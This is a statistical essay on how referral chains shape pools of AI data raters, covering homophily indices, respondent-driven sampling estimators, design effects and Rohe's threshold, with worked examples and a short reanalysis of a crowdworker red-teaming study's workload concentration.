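A company with a referral log doesn't need to ask its raters for nicknames. An auditor picks one trait, looks it up for both people in each referral, and counts the combinations. The invented log below has 100 referrals, and none of the recruits has referred anyone yet.

| Recruiter | Recruit works in software | Recruit works elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
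| Works in software | 42 | 18 | 60 |
| Works elsewhere | 14 | 26 | 40 |
| Total | 56 | 44 | 100 |

Thirty-two referrals crossed between the groups. Random matching of recruiters and recruits would have produced about 49 (60 × 0.44 + 40 × 0.56). Software workers made 70% of their referrals within their own group, which made up 56% of the recruits, so their homophily index is (0.70 − 0.56)/(1 − 0.56), or about 0.32. The other group's index is about 0.38.

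If $q$ is the recruits' own shares, the index measures whether recruiters in different groups bring in different people. If 70% of each recruiter's recruits worked in software, the index would be zero, however skewed the pool became. If everyone in the log worked in software, the index would be undefined, because it would be zero divided by zero.

To see whether referrals change the pool, the auditor should take $q$ from people who applied without a referrer. At the call centre, this gives an index of about 0.29 for women and 0.14 for men. If software workers made up only 30% of the unreferred applicants in the invented log, their index would rise to 0.57 and the index for the others would fall to −0.17. The second index would be negative because the share of software workers would be slightly higher among the people the others referred than among unreferred applicants.

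The gap between 32 and 49 could be due to chance. To test this, the auditor keeps the referrals fixed, shuffles the recruits' labels ("software" or "elsewhere") at random and counts the cross-group referrals. Repeating this a thousand or more times shows the range of counts that chance alone would produce. In this example, about 95% of the counts would fall between 40 and 58, and fewer than one in a thousand would be as low as 32. In a longer chain, where recruits go on to recruit others, each person must have the same shuffled label as a recruit and as a recruiter. Yin and colleagues used a closely related test, keeping the network fixed and assigning traits at random 1,000 times.

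Shuffling recruits one at a time overstates the evidence for homophily if a few people made most of the referrals. If one software engineer brings in 40 colleagues, those referrals are evidence about only one person's contacts. It is safer to keep each recruiter's recruits together and shuffle the recruiters' labels. If only four people made all the referrals, two from each group, there are six ways to assign the labels. Even the most extreme result would then turn up by chance one time in six, so the test could not establish homophily, however many referrals the log contained.

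Shuffling labels within groups helps separate overlapping traits. For example, if software workers are concentrated in India and people refer within their own country, occupation will appear to matter even if it doesn't. Shuffling occupation labels only among people in the same country removes that effect. The auditor should also expect some false alarms, because among 20 traits with no homophily, about one will appear significant at the 5% level by chance.

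Public health researchers already report homophily in referral samples trait by trait, often as the ratio of actual to expected same-group referrals, where 1 means no homophily. In the software example, the ratio is 68/51.2, or about 1.33. In *Social networks of men who have sex with men*, a study in two Tanzanian cities, the ratio in Dar es Salaam was 1.66 for HIV status and 1.15 for openness about being gay. *Evaluation of respondent-driven sampling in seven studies of people who use drugs* gives ratios from 1.13 to 1.55 for a participant's drug of choice. The researchers could find this clustering only because they had asked about these traits.

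### Where a log misleads

A homophily index can vary widely by chance when a group is small. If a group makes up 10% of the recruits and its members refer five people, there is a 59% chance that all five will come from outside the group even if nobody has a preference. *Understanding recruitment*, which compared two ways of choosing the first people in referral chains, found that sex workers tended to recruit other sex workers under one method (0.10) and to avoid them under the other (−0.20). Among men who have sex with men, one score was −1.0, the lowest possible, because none had recruited another. An auditor should print the number of referrals beside every index and be very reluctant to interpret one based on only a handful.

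The log also omits the people recruiters passed over. Crawford and colleagues proved that researchers generally cannot calculate either homophily or preferential recruitment exactly from a record of referrals, even if it includes the number of contacts each person reports. They examined the resulting uncertainty in a study of 527 people who injected drugs in Hartford, Connecticut. Unusually, participants in that study had also named the people they could have recruited, and researchers had identified those people. For gender, the full data put preferential recruitment at only 0.4 percentage points, while the log alone allowed any value from −19 to +53 points.

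Simulations are somewhat more encouraging. In *Estimation and correction of bias in network simulations based on respondent-driven sampling*, referral samples gave the correct level of gender homophily on average when recruiters chose randomly among their contacts, but overstated it by about 15% when recruiters favoured their own gender. This finding helps in interpreting a referral sample only if we know how its recruiters chose.

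The difference between the two causes matters when a company wants to change the pattern, but not when it is judging how skewed a pool has become, because the recruits are equally alike either way. Mercor may be able to tell the causes apart better than most companies, because some of its members upload their LinkedIn contacts. If half of a member's qualified contacts are women but nearly all the people that member invites are men, the skew probably comes from the member's choice of whom to invite.

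Missing and false links are harder to fix. In Hartford, 119 participants said they had given a recruitment coupon to someone other than the person who eventually used it. *Where does AI come from?* (2025) describes well-regarded platform workers in Africa who pass tasks on to relatives and friends without formally employing them. A log would show these closely connected raters as one person. If links go missing at random, the index mainly becomes noisier. But if one group recruits through referral links and another through WhatsApp, the log will miss most of the second group's ties, and that group's index may rest on the few atypical members who used referral links.

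None of these methods works on a trait that nobody recorded, and several unrecorded traits are likely to matter in rater pools, such as political values, religious belief and views on AI. McPherson and colleagues distinguish status homophily, which concerns traits such as age and occupation, from value homophily, which concerns attitudes and beliefs. They note that shared values often follow from shared social positions, so demographic data may pick up some of the clustering by values. But demographic data would miss a group of friends who met through a campaign against AI, or at an AI start-up, if the group was evenly mixed by age and gender.

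The obvious way to find out whether recruiters and their recruits have similar views is to ask them. Raters may not want to tell an employer how they vote, so an outside researcher could survey a random sample of recruiters and their recruits and give the company only the totals. The researcher could also have recruiters and recruits judge the same answers separately, then check whether real pairs agree more often than randomly shuffled pairs. Higher agreement would suggest a shared outlook, even if nobody could say what it was, but it could also mean that the recruiter had coached the recruit.

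## Predicting where a chain of referrals leads

A homophily index describes past referrals. It does not show what the pool will look like after several more rounds, or how much influence the first few members will still have. Public health researchers have worked on these questions since 1997, when the sociologist Douglas Heckathorn introduced respondent-driven sampling. They wanted to survey groups for whom no list exists, such as people who inject drugs, so they had to find participants by referral and then work out what they could infer from the sample about the rest of the group.

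### How respondent-driven sampling works

*Methods for Inference from Respondent-Driven Sampling Data* (Gile, Beaudry and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual procedure. Researchers pick two to ten seeds, who should be as different from each other as possible. They interview and pay each seed, then give them a few numbered coupons, usually three, to pass on to others in the target population. Anyone who brings in a coupon and is eligible gets an interview, a payment and coupons of their own, and the recruiter gets a bonus.

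The numbers on the coupons show who recruited whom. Researchers also ask participants how many people they know in the target population, a number called the participant's degree. They use it to correct for the fact that well-connected people are more likely to be recruited.

The limit on coupons makes the chains long. If everyone recruits three people, a single seed leads to 121 participants after four waves and 364 after five. If everyone recruits 20, the second wave brings in 400. A researcher who wants 300 participants would need five waves under the first rule and two under the second, and most of the people in a two-wave sample are friends of the seed's friends.

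A study of jazz musicians shows why researchers use referral sampling. In 2004 Salganik and Heckathorn, in *Sampling and Estimation in Hidden Populations Using Respondent-Driven Sampling*, compared a random sample from the musicians' union with a referral sample in the same city. In San Francisco, 81.6% of the jazz musicians in the union sample had had their work played on the radio, compared with an estimated 31.4% based on the referral sample. Nobody knows the true figure, but the union's membership very likely favours successful musicians.

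### The share a chain settles at

Suppose that a population has two groups, A and B, and that a recruit's group depends only on the group of the person who recruited them. Recruitment is then a Markov chain, a process in which the chances for the next step depend only on the current state. Let $s_{AB}$ be the chance that an A member's recruit is a B, and $s_{BA}$ the chance that a B member's recruit is an A. If everyone recruits the same number of people and A makes up a share $a_t$ of wave $t$, then

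$$a_{t+1} = a_t(1-s_{AB}) + (1-a_t)\,s_{BA}$$

The share stops changing when as many places pass from A to B as from B to A, that is, when $a\,s_{AB} = (1-a)\,s_{BA}$. Solving for $a$ gives the long-run share:

$$a^* = \frac{s_{BA}}{s_{BA}+s_{AB}}$$

The seeds do not appear in this formula. If A members recruit other A members 80% of the time and B members recruit A members 30% of the time, then $s_{AB}$ is 0.2, $s_{BA}$ is 0.3 and the long-run share of A is 60%, whoever started the chain.

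The seeds do affect how long the chain takes to reach the long-run shares. Each wave multiplies the remaining gap by $1-s_{AB}-s_{BA}$, which is 0.5 in this example. This factor is also the homophily index if $q$ is the group's long-run share of the chain. Suppose instead that both groups recruit their own members much more often, so that A members recruit other A members 95% of the time and B members recruit A members only 7.5% of the time. The long-run share of A is still 60%, but each wave now leaves 87.5% of the gap. The table shows both chains when all the seeds belong to A.

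| Wave | Share of A, weaker homophily | Share of A, stronger homophily |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (seeds) | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 80% | 95% |
| 2 | 70% | 91% |
| 3 | 65% | 87% |
| 4 | 62.5% | 83% |
| Long run | 60% | 60% |

The first chain comes within one percentage point of 60% by the sixth wave. The second needs 28 waves to get that close, and according to Gile and colleagues, real studies nearly always have fewer than 20. If the seeds had all belonged to B, A's share in wave four would have been 56% in the first chain and 25% in the second. So with strong homophily, two pools that recruit in the same way could differ greatly in makeup for many waves, only because different people started them.

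The sample also includes the seeds and all earlier waves. If everyone recruits two people, the seeds and the first four waves together are 66% A in the first chain and 87% A in the second. An auditor who looks only at recent recruits will therefore think the whole sample is closer to the long-run share of A than it is.

Real recruitment departs from this model in at least two ways. First, some people recruit more than others, as the workplace studies of referral found. If A members in the first example make twice as many referrals as B members, the long-run share of A rises from 60% to 72%, even though each group still refers the same mix of people.

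People in the same group also differ in whom they recruit. Gile and colleagues report that drug users with HIV are more likely to recruit people without HIV if their own recruiter didn't have it. This suggests that each group contains smaller clusters, so the seeds' influence probably fades more slowly than a two-group calculation predicts. The review's most extreme case is sex workers in China, who are divided into tiers by where they find clients. Coupons rarely pass between tiers, so a chain tends to stay in the tier where it started.

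### From the chain's share to the population's share

A group's share of a referral chain can settle at a value that differs from its share of the population. Heckathorn's 1997 paper avoided this problem by assuming conditions under which the two shares would be equal. Gile and colleagues call those assumptions "quite heroic" and say they were never widely believed. In 2002 Heckathorn proposed a model based on reciprocity, the idea that if one person could recruit another, the second could also have recruited the first. Salganik and Heckathorn built their estimator on this model.

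Their argument counts the same ties twice. Let $N_A$ be the number of people in group A, $D_A$ their average degree and $C_{AB}$ the proportion of their ties that lead to group B. Group A then has $N_A D_A C_{AB}$ ties to group B. Counting from the other end, group B has $N_B D_B C_{BA}$ ties to group A, and if ties are mutual, the two numbers must be equal. Dividing by the population size and using the fact that the two groups' shares add up to 1 gives

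$$P_A = \frac{D_B\,C_{BA}}{D_A\,C_{AB}+D_B\,C_{BA}}$$

Salganik and Heckathorn drew a small example network in which circles had four ties each on average. A quarter of those ties led to diamonds, an average of one per circle. Diamonds had three ties each on average, and half of those led to circles, an average of 1.5 per diamond. The formula gives the share of circles as 1.5/(1 + 1.5), or 60%, which matches their actual share of the network.

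If recruiters choose at random among their contacts, $C_{AB}$ is the same as $s_{AB}$ and the referral records supply an estimate of it. When both groups have the same average degree, the degrees cancel and the formula becomes the long-run share of the chain. They don't cancel if A members know more people. Suppose that in the first example A members know twice as many people as B members do. Then

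$$P_A = \frac{1\times 0.3}{2\times 0.2 + 1\times 0.3} = \frac{3}{7}$$

Group A is about 43% of the population, but the chain settles at 60% because it reaches people with many contacts more often. Adding waves brings the sample closer to 60% rather than to the group's actual share.

A referral sample also exaggerates the average degrees. Suppose half the people in a population know two others and half know ten, so the true average is six. In the long run, a chain reaches the well-connected people five times as often as the rest, so the plain average of the sample is about 8.7. To correct for this, Salganik and Heckathorn divide the number of participants by the sum of $1/d$, where $d$ is each participant's degree. In this example, a sample of five participants with ten contacts and one with two gives 6/(5/10 + 1/2) = 6, the true average.

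In 2008 Volz and Heckathorn, in *Probability Based Estimation Theory for Respondent Driven Sampling*, proposed a simpler estimator that weights every participant by $1/d$. If $y_i$ is 1 for participants in group A and 0 for the others, the estimated share is

$$\hat{P}_A = \frac{\sum_i y_i/d_i}{\sum_i 1/d_i}$$

In the example with the 60% chain, A members count half as much as B members, so A's weighted share is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.4), which is again 3/7. The formula also works for quantities such as income.

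The two estimators differ when the chain has not yet settled. If all the seeds are A members and A members again know twice as many people, the Volz–Heckathorn estimate from the seeds and first four waves is about 50% with weaker homophily and 76% with stronger homophily, because it reweights a sample that still contains too many A members. The Salganik–Heckathorn estimate is 43% on average in both cases, because it uses the rates at which each group recruits the other, and those rates are correct from the first wave. However, it depends more heavily on people recruiting at random.

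Both estimators assume that the same person could enter the sample repeatedly, which is nearly harmless if the sample is a small part of the population but can bias the estimate if a study interviews most of it. Suppose 20% of a population has a disease, and people with the disease know three times as many others as people without it. If researchers interviewed almost everybody, about 20% of the sample would have the disease, but weighting by $1/d$ would reduce the estimate to about 8%.

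Gile (2010), in *Improved Inference for Respondent-Driven Sampling Data with Application to HIV Prevalence Estimation*, treats recruitment as successive draws without replacement. At each draw, each remaining person's chance of selection is proportional to their degree $d$. The method starts with a guess about how many people in the population have each degree. It simulates many samples from that population, counts how often people of each degree are selected, and uses the result to improve the guess. Gile recommends three rounds with at least 2,000 simulated samples in each. The final weights are close to $1/d$ when the population is very large and equal for everyone when the sample includes the whole population.

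Gile's method requires the size of the population, which researchers who study hidden groups seldom know, but they can try several plausible sizes and see whether the estimate changes. The problem may also be rare in ordinary studies, since the evidence that Gile and colleagues review suggests that sampling up to about a fifth of a population causes little bias.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

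In Salganik and Heckathorn's simulations with 500 participants, the average estimate was within a tenth of a percentage point of the truth, even when the seeds were chosen in proportion to the square of their degree. But in those simulations people could enter the sample more than once and recruited at random, as the theory requires.

Gile and Handcock, in *Respondent-Driven Sampling*, used more realistic conditions. They simulated 1,000 networks for each setting and simulated infection in 20% of the people. Most networks had 1,000 people, with seven contacts each on average. Each sample started with ten seeds. Each participant recruited two others where possible, and nobody could take part twice. The sample typically reached its target of 500 people during the fifth wave.

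The Volz–Heckathorn estimate of the infection rate was too high when all the seeds were infected and too low when none were. The error was larger with infected seeds because infected people were the smaller group and associated more with one another. Six seeds and six waves gave less biased results than 20 seeds and four waves. Gile and Handcock still advise against using too few seeds, since only seeds join without a referral from another participant, and varied seeds may be the best way to reach some parts of the population.

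They then increased the homophily, making a tie between two infected people 13 times as likely as a tie between an infected and an uninfected person, up from five times. At these odds, the share of an infected person's contacts who were infected rose from about 55% to about 76%. Unrepresentative seeds now caused much more bias. Even when the seeds were chosen without regard to infection, the variance of the estimates was 3.5 times as high, because a recruit who resembles the recruiter adds less new information.

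Dropping the seeds and the first wave removed nearly all the bias, but dropping the second wave as well brought it back in the opposite direction, because people in the discarded waves cannot reappear in later ones. If infected people recruited only one another, 20 infected seeds, their 40 recruits and the next 80 would use up 140 of the 200 infected people in the population, and the later waves would contain far too few infected people.

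Depletion also affects the choice of estimator. The Salganik–Heckathorn estimator should handle unrepresentative seeds better in a population that never runs out. In Gile and Handcock's simulations, the samples included half the population. Infected participants ran out of infected friends to recruit and recruited uninfected ones instead, which made the groups look more mixed than they were. The Volz–Heckathorn estimator was more accurate in nearly all settings.

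Sometimes it is better not to weight the sample. In *Bias-Variance and Breadth-Depth Tradeoffs in Respondent-Driven Sampling*, Nesterko and Blitzstein simulated samples of 300 and compared the Volz–Heckathorn estimator with the plain average. On networks where people tended to know others with similar values of the trait being measured, the plain average had less bias and less variance. Weighting usually helped on networks where people with higher values also had more contacts. This makes sense because weighting by number of contacts can only correct a skew that comes from number of contacts, and otherwise mostly adds noise.

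A field test needs a population whose characteristics researchers already know. *Evaluation of Respondent-Driven Sampling* (McCreesh, Frost and colleagues, 2012) used one in rural Uganda, where a health project visited every household in 25 villages each year. The target population was the 2,402 men the project had recorded as heads of household. Ten seeds received three coupons each, and the rewards were soap, salt or school books worth about a dollar. In 54 days the chains recruited 927 men, including the seeds. Some chains ended after three waves and one lasted 16, and four of the ten seeds accounted for 77% of the recruits.

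The unweighted sample matched the population closely on many traits, but it included too few men under 30 (14% of the sample, compared with 22% of the population) and too few men in the highest socioeconomic group (18%, compared with 26%).

The estimators failed to correct these errors. The weighted figure was closer to the truth than the unweighted one in only 31% to 37% of comparisons, depending on the estimator and the sample size. Weighting raised the typical error slightly, from about six percentage points to seven. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 50% to 74% of the time.

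Interviews with villagers explained much of this. Some older men didn't consider unmarried younger men heads of household, so they didn't offer them coupons. A bar of soap is also a weaker incentive for richer men. Neither cause depends on how many people a man knows. Young men's networks were not much smaller than older men's, and recruiters of all ages passed young men over, so neither the degrees nor the recruitment rates between groups showed that anyone was missing.

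McCreesh and colleagues used the census to calculate each kind of man's real chance of recruitment. Weighting the sample by those chances improved 87% of the full-sample estimates, but anyone with such a census would not need the referral sample.

This was a single sample, and the results might differ elsewhere. Still, the researchers suggest that it may have been close to a best case, because the men knew one another well and had no reason to hide. They conclude that respondent-driven sampling is a form of convenience sampling, possibly a better one.

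### Testing the assumptions against paid referral

Even the modest success in Uganda is hard to repeat at companies that recruit raters. Their referral schemes resemble respondent-driven sampling in that they reward the recruiter and record each link, but they violate every assumption that its estimators depend on.

The estimators need ties to be mutual because they count them from both ends. Salganik and Heckathorn advise researchers to ask each recruit about the recruiter and to discard links between strangers. Mercor's referral records can contain such links. Even in careful studies, ties may not be mutual. When interviewers in Uganda asked recruiters whom they knew, the recruiters named only 30% of the people they later recruited.

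Recruiters also have to choose at random among their contacts. Volz and Heckathorn argued that recruiters usually do, and that a non-random choice does no harm if it is unrelated to degree and to the trait under study. Ten years later, Gile and colleagues cited growing evidence that people favour some contacts over others. In Gile and Handcock's simulations, making an infected contact 20% more likely to receive a coupon was enough to bias the estimates upward.

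Paid referral makes it implausible that people choose at random whom to refer. A coupon study pays the same bonus for any eligible recruit, whereas Mercor's referrers earn more when a recruit is well paid and nothing when no project hires the recruit, so they have reason to pick the friends most likely to get a job. If a developer wants to know what share of potential raters have a doctorate, this incentive directly affects how many people with doctorates are referred.

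A company's hiring preference has a larger effect on a referral chain than on a stack of applications, because the people it hires become the next recruiters. In the earlier example, the chain settles at 60% A. If the company is twice as likely to hire a referred A as a referred B, screening a single group of applicants that is 60% A would produce hires that are 75% A. In the referral chain, the long-run share is 81% if each hire brings in the same number of new hires. It is 84% if each hire sends the same number of invitations, because A members' invitations succeed more often.

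Every estimator requires data on degree, which companies generally don't record. In the first example, the same recruitment rates are consistent with a population that is 43% A if A members know twice as many people as B members, 60% A if they know equally many, and 75% A if they know half as many. A count of LinkedIn contacts would not reliably measure degree, because most of those contacts may be ineligible for the work. When asked directly, participants in Uganda seemed to round their answers to multiples of five, and Gile and colleagues warn that such rounding can cause considerable bias.

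The network has to be connected, meaning that a path of acquaintances links any two people. Volz and Heckathorn regard this as a mild requirement, because in a purely random network where people have five ties on average, about 99% belong to a single connected cluster. Doctors in one country may be connected this way, but when Yin and colleagues mapped contacts among workers on Mechanical Turk, nearly 87% of the workers reported no ties, so a referral chain confined to the reported ties would have missed most of the platform's workers.

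A chain also needs enough waves for the seeds' influence to fade, and generous limits on invitations let a pool fill in fewer waves. Under a limit as high as Mercor's, four people with 50 recruits each could fill a pool of 200 in a single wave. If all four belonged to A, the share of A among their recruits would be 80% in the first example and 95% in the second. A company that stops recruiting when the project is full will usually stop long before the seeds' influence has faded.

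Even if a company met all these conditions, the estimate would describe only the people its chains could reach. They have the right qualifications and know somebody in the business, and they represent a model's users poorly.

Companies may be able to collect some of the missing data more easily than health researchers can. In a follow-up to the Uganda study, McCreesh, Copas and colleagues (2013), in *Respondent Driven Sampling*, asked recruiters about the men to whom they had offered coupons and weighted the sample for differences in who turned up. This reduced the error in socioeconomic status estimates by 38% but did little for age, which fits the explanation that recruiters hadn't offered coupons to young men. Mercor could use its records of each recruit's progress to see which groups drop out after an invitation, but not to see who never received one.

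### Using the theory as a forecast

The recruitment model is still useful for predicting the pool itself, since this does not require knowing the population. The rates in a company's log already reflect its referrers' preferences and its own screening, so as long as these stay the same, the model can roughly predict the pool they will produce.

In the invented log of 100 referrals from the previous section, 30% of the software workers' recruits worked elsewhere, and 35% of the other recruiters' recruits worked in software. Software workers made 60% of the referrals and were 56% of the recruits. If everyone refers equally often, they should be about 55% of the next wave, and their long-run share is 0.35/(0.35 + 0.30), or about 54%. Referrals are slowly reducing software workers' share of this pool, despite the clear homophily in the log. Homophily alone makes the starting mix last longer but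 does not make a group's share grow.

The forecast's accuracy depends on the estimated referral rates. With 60 and 40 referrals from the two groups, and treating each referral as independent, the 95% range for the long-run share is roughly 40% to 68%. The range would be wider if a few people had made most of the referrals. An auditor should also use the number of recruits each group actually brings in, rather than assume the groups recruit equally. As in the earlier example, this can change the long-run share by more than 10 percentage points.

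The theory also suggests comparing chains that started with different people. If the software engineers' chains and the nurses' chains have similar compositions by the fourth wave, the seeds probably no longer matter much for the traits compared. If the chains still differ widely, the pool's make-up depends on how many places each set happened to fill, and the company can change it by adding seeds from other groups or limiting how many people each member may invite. Either step would make the pool less dependent on its first few members, though people's chances of selection would still be unknown.

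## Counting how many independent judgements a pool is worth

A referral chain can run long enough to reach the right mix of groups and still give unreliable results. A pool that is exactly half women might consist of 30 circles of friends, each with its own idea of what counts as rude. Another 30 equally balanced circles could give a rather different answer. The average over many such pools may be right, but a developer hires only one. Results are also unreliable when a few raters do most of the work, because they depend on who those few are.

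Statisticians measure this loss of precision with the design effect, which is the variance of an estimate divided by the variance that a simple random sample of the same size would give. Dividing the number of people by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of randomly chosen people who would give an equally precise estimate. With a design effect of 10, a pool of 500 is worth 50 people. Both numbers can differ between questions, so the same pool could be worth nearly 500 people for judging whether an answer contains an arithmetic error and far fewer for judging whether it is tactful.

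### When a few people do most of the work

Suppose that rater $i$ supplies $w_i$ judgements and that the developer averages all the judgements together. If the raters are independent and each has a fixed tendency, such as being strict about insults, the variance of the average is proportional to $\sum w_i^2/(\sum w_i)^2$. With $n$ raters who do equal work, this is $1/n$. The effective number of raters is therefore

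$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\sum w_i)^2}{\sum w_i^2}$$

This formula comes from the survey statistician Leslie Kish and also measures the precision lost when an analyst weights a skewed sample. Three raters who supply 80, 10 and 10 judgements are worth about one and a half equally active raters. Extra judgements from a busy rater cover more answers, which helps train a reward model, but they add no information about how people differ.

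An early Anthropic project shows how uneven the work can be. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, hired 324 crowdworkers in the United States to attack the company's models, 307 through Mechanical Turk and 17 through the freelance platform Upwork. The workers made 38,961 attacks and picked the more harmful of two replies at each turn of a conversation, so the project produced preference data as well as a list of faults.

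About 50 of the workers made about 80% of the attacks. That comes to more than 600 attacks each, compared with fewer than 30 each for everyone else. If the work had been equal within each of these two groups, Kish's formula would give

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{0.8^2/50 + 0.2^2/274} \approx 77$$

People within each group surely did unequal amounts of work, so the real figure is lower. If ten people had made half of all the attacks, for example, the figure would be about 37.

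The pool's demographics are harder to interpret for the same reason. Only 115 of the workers answered a demographic survey. Ganguli and colleagues report that 66% of them had at least a college degree, though their table adds up to 64%, and compare this with a census figure of 32.9%. The survey was anonymous, so nobody can match the answers to the attacks. Graduates made at least 80% of the attacks if all 50 of the busiest workers had degrees, but at most 20% if none of them did.

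Some of the attacks were also near-duplicates. A few workers asked for an insulting term starting with a given letter for some group, then repeated the request with a different group and letter. Mechanical Turk workers earned a fixed sum for every five conversations, which rewarded this kind of shortcut.

The concentration probably matters little for the study's main result, that models trained with RLHF became harder to attack as they grew. The researchers assigned workers to models at random, and the result held when they reanalysed the data with an allowance for each worker's skill. An overall figure, such as the roughly 35% of attacks that workers rated as successful, depends more on the habits of the busiest 50. When three reviewers rated the success of a sample of 1,000 attacks, their agreement with the attackers and one another was only 0.32, on a scale where 0 is the level expected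 by chance and 1 is perfect.

### When recruits resemble their recruiters

Equal work doesn't make raters independent. Suppose a pool consists of clusters of $m$ people who came through the same referrer, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the judgements of two people in the same cluster. If $\rho$ is 0, clustering does no harm. If it is 1, each cluster is worth one person. In between, the design effect is

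$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

For 1,000 raters in clusters of 10, with a correlation of $\rho = 0.1$ within clusters, the design effect is 1.9 and the pool is worth about 526 independent raters. Nobody would notice a correlation this small from a few conversations with the raters, yet it cuts the effective sample size by nearly half.

If the developer hired another 1,000 people in 100 new clusters, the pool's effective size would double to 1,053. Hiring them through the 100 existing referrers would raise it only to 690, and it could never exceed 1,000, however many more people those referrers brought in.

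The homophily index can't stand in for $\rho$, because homophily on a trait that has no bearing on the judgement costs no precision.

### Rohe's threshold

Referrals rarely form tidy clusters, because recruits recruit others. In the two-group model from the previous section, let $\lambda$ be the fraction of the gap from the long-run mix that remains after each wave. The group memberships of two people $d$ referrals apart have a correlation of $\lambda^d$. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, the correlation is 0.5 between a recruiter and a recruit, 0.25 between two recruits of the same person, and about 0.06 between two people with different recruiters who were both recruited by the same person.

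Distant relatives are less alike, but there are more of them. If each person recruits $r$ others on average, going back one more generation multiplies the number of relatives in the same wave by $r$. It also puts them two referrals further away, which multiplies the correlation by $\lambda^2$. Each further generation therefore adds $r\lambda^2$ times as much total correlation as the one before. If this factor is below 1, distant relatives soon stop mattering, but if it is above 1, the design effect keeps growing with the pool.

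Rohe (2015), in *Network driven sampling; a critical threshold for design effects*, proved that the change happens at

$$r = \frac{1}{\lambda^2}$$

The two chains in the previous section had $\lambda$ equal to 0.5 and 0.875, so their thresholds are 4 and about 1.3 recruits per person. If everyone recruits two people, only the chain with stronger homophily is past its threshold. The next table shows the model's effective sample size for estimating group A's long-run share of each chain, starting from ten independent seeds drawn at random from the long-run mix.

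| Waves after the seeds | People | Worth if λ = 0.5 | Worth if λ = 0.875 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 150 | 47 | 15 |
| 4 | 310 | 86 | 18 |
| 5 | 630 | 160 | 22 |
| 6 | 1,270 | 307 | 28 |
| 7 | 2,550 | 596 | 35 |

When homophily is weaker, doubling the pool nearly doubles the number of independent judgements it is worth, but when homophily is stronger, going from 150 people to 2,550 adds the equivalent of only 20. Past the threshold, each wave eventually multiplies the typical error by $\lambda$, however many people are in it. When $\lambda$ is 0.875, halving the error takes about five more waves. The pool must then be roughly 37 times as large if everyone recruits two people and 300 times as large if everyone recruits three, compared with four times as large for a random sample.

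Most judgements depend only partly on which group a rater belongs to, so the damage is usually milder. Suppose that 60% of group A and 40% of group B would call a remark offensive. Under the same conditions, with strong homophily, 630 people would be worth about 310 independent judgements for estimating the overall rate, and 2,550 people would be worth about 680. Hiring four times as many people would therefore only slightly more than double the number of independent judgements.

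The threshold applies to a pool that keeps growing, and Rohe's model allows the same person to enter more than once. But the pattern also appeared when Rohe simulated sampling without repeat entries. The simulated networks had 10,000 people, and each participant recruited two others on average, which puts the threshold at a $\lambda$ of about 0.71. As the samples grew to 500, the design effect stayed roughly flat when $\lambda$ was 0.6 and rose quickly when it was 0.8.

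To apply the threshold, an auditor needs the ratio of each wave's size to that of the wave before. Dividing the total number of referrals by the total number of raters doesn't give this ratio. The result is always less than one, because everyone except the seeds came from exactly one referral. The ratio between waves could be large at a company with generous referral limits. If it were 50, any $\lambda$ above 0.14 would be past the threshold.

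### How large the loss is in real networks

Goel and Salganik (2010), in *Assessing respondent-driven sampling*, tested the method on 85 real networks whose members' traits were already known. One covered 4,430 people in Colorado Springs, many of them sex workers or drug users, and the others were friendship networks in American schools. Each simulated sample started with ten seeds and stopped at 500 people, and each participant recruited between zero and three others, 1.5 on average. They simulated 10,000 samples on each network.

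The estimates were almost exactly right on average, but individual samples varied widely. The median design effect was 11.0 in Colorado Springs and 5.9 in the schools, so a sample of 500 was typically only as precise as a simple random sample of about 45 people in Colorado Springs and 85 in the schools. Researchers planning real studies had assumed design effects below 2.5. The simulations also favoured the method, because people recruited at random among their contacts and nobody refused to take part.

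When Goel and Salganik counted only friendships that both students had named, the median design effect in the schools rose from 5.9 to 18.9. Paid referrals between close colleagues may be more like these mutual friendships than like looser ties, but some of the increase could be because the stricter rule left each student with fewer contacts.

The more hopeful design effects reported from field studies could well be too low. According to *Sample Size Calculations for Population Size Estimation Studies Using Multiplier Methods*, reviews of real surveys put most of them between 2 and 4. But researchers in the field have only one sample, so they must estimate how much other samples would have differed from it. When Goel and Salganik tested the standard way of doing this in simulations, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 52% of the time in Colorado Springs and 62% in the schools,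 for the median trait in each.

### Why the usual error estimates are too small

The problem arises partly because the standard method simulates new samples as a single line in which each person recruits exactly one other, even if the real referrals branched. As Rohe points out, a single line can never cross the threshold, so the simulated samples vary too little.

The other fault is more troublesome because it concerns what the log contains. The usual methods compare each recruit's group with the recruiter's and assume nothing else about the recruiter matters. In *Network Structure and Biased Variance Estimation in Respondent Driven Sampling*, Verdery, Mouw and colleagues (2015) worked out what happens if an unrecorded trait also shapes people's ties.

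In one of their examples, a population has two equal groups. Half of each group knows only people in that group, and the other half has all the ties between the groups. Since 23.8% of all ties cross between groups, estimating $\lambda$ from a referral log would give about 0.52. But a chain that enters the closed half of either group tends to stay there long, so the true value is about 0.95. For a single chain of 100 people, the usual method would estimate a design effect of 3.2, when the real one is 19.1. Using the log to find Rohe's threshold would give 3.6 recruits per person instead of 1.1.

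In another example, only 16.7% of ties cross between the groups, but the closed halves are less isolated and the true design effect is 7.6. An auditor who ranked these two populations by homophily would therefore be wrong about which one threatens precision more. A software company's staff might have the same kind of split, with some engineers who know people in many professions and others who know only engineers, but both would have the same occupation in a referral log.

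Verdery and colleagues then checked the assumption in 215 real networks from schools and from Facebook at American universities. It failed in every network where they could test it. Yet roughly half of the simulated samples of 200 people passed the same test, so a researcher with one sample would often have seen no warning. Homophily in the sample didn't reliably predict the size of the error either. The worst case was the estimated share of first-year students at a university, for which the nominal 95% intervals from one common method contained the true value only 36.5% of the time.

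A division in a referral network can make estimates less reliable even when the study isn't measuring the trait that divides it. Goel and Salganik (2009) give the example of a network divided by race, which can also make estimates of the gender mix less reliable. Similarly, a split between two online communities could make a rater pool's view of tactful answers unstable, even if no question on the form mentions either community.

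### Getting more from the same number of people

These large losses are partly a result of how people analyse referral samples. A plain average, or one weighted only by how many people each participant knows, ignores the fact that some judgements largely repeat others. Roch and Rohe (2017), in *Generalized least squares can overcome the critical threshold in respondent-driven sampling*, used a method that takes the correlations between participants into account and chooses the weights that give the smallest variance. If everyone recruits two people and the correlations are known, this removes the threshold. In the two-group model the design effect settles at

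$$\frac{1+\lambda}{1-\lambda}$$

which is 3 for a $\lambda$ of 0.5 and 15 for 0.875. The 2,550 people in the last row of the table would be worth about 180 instead of 35.
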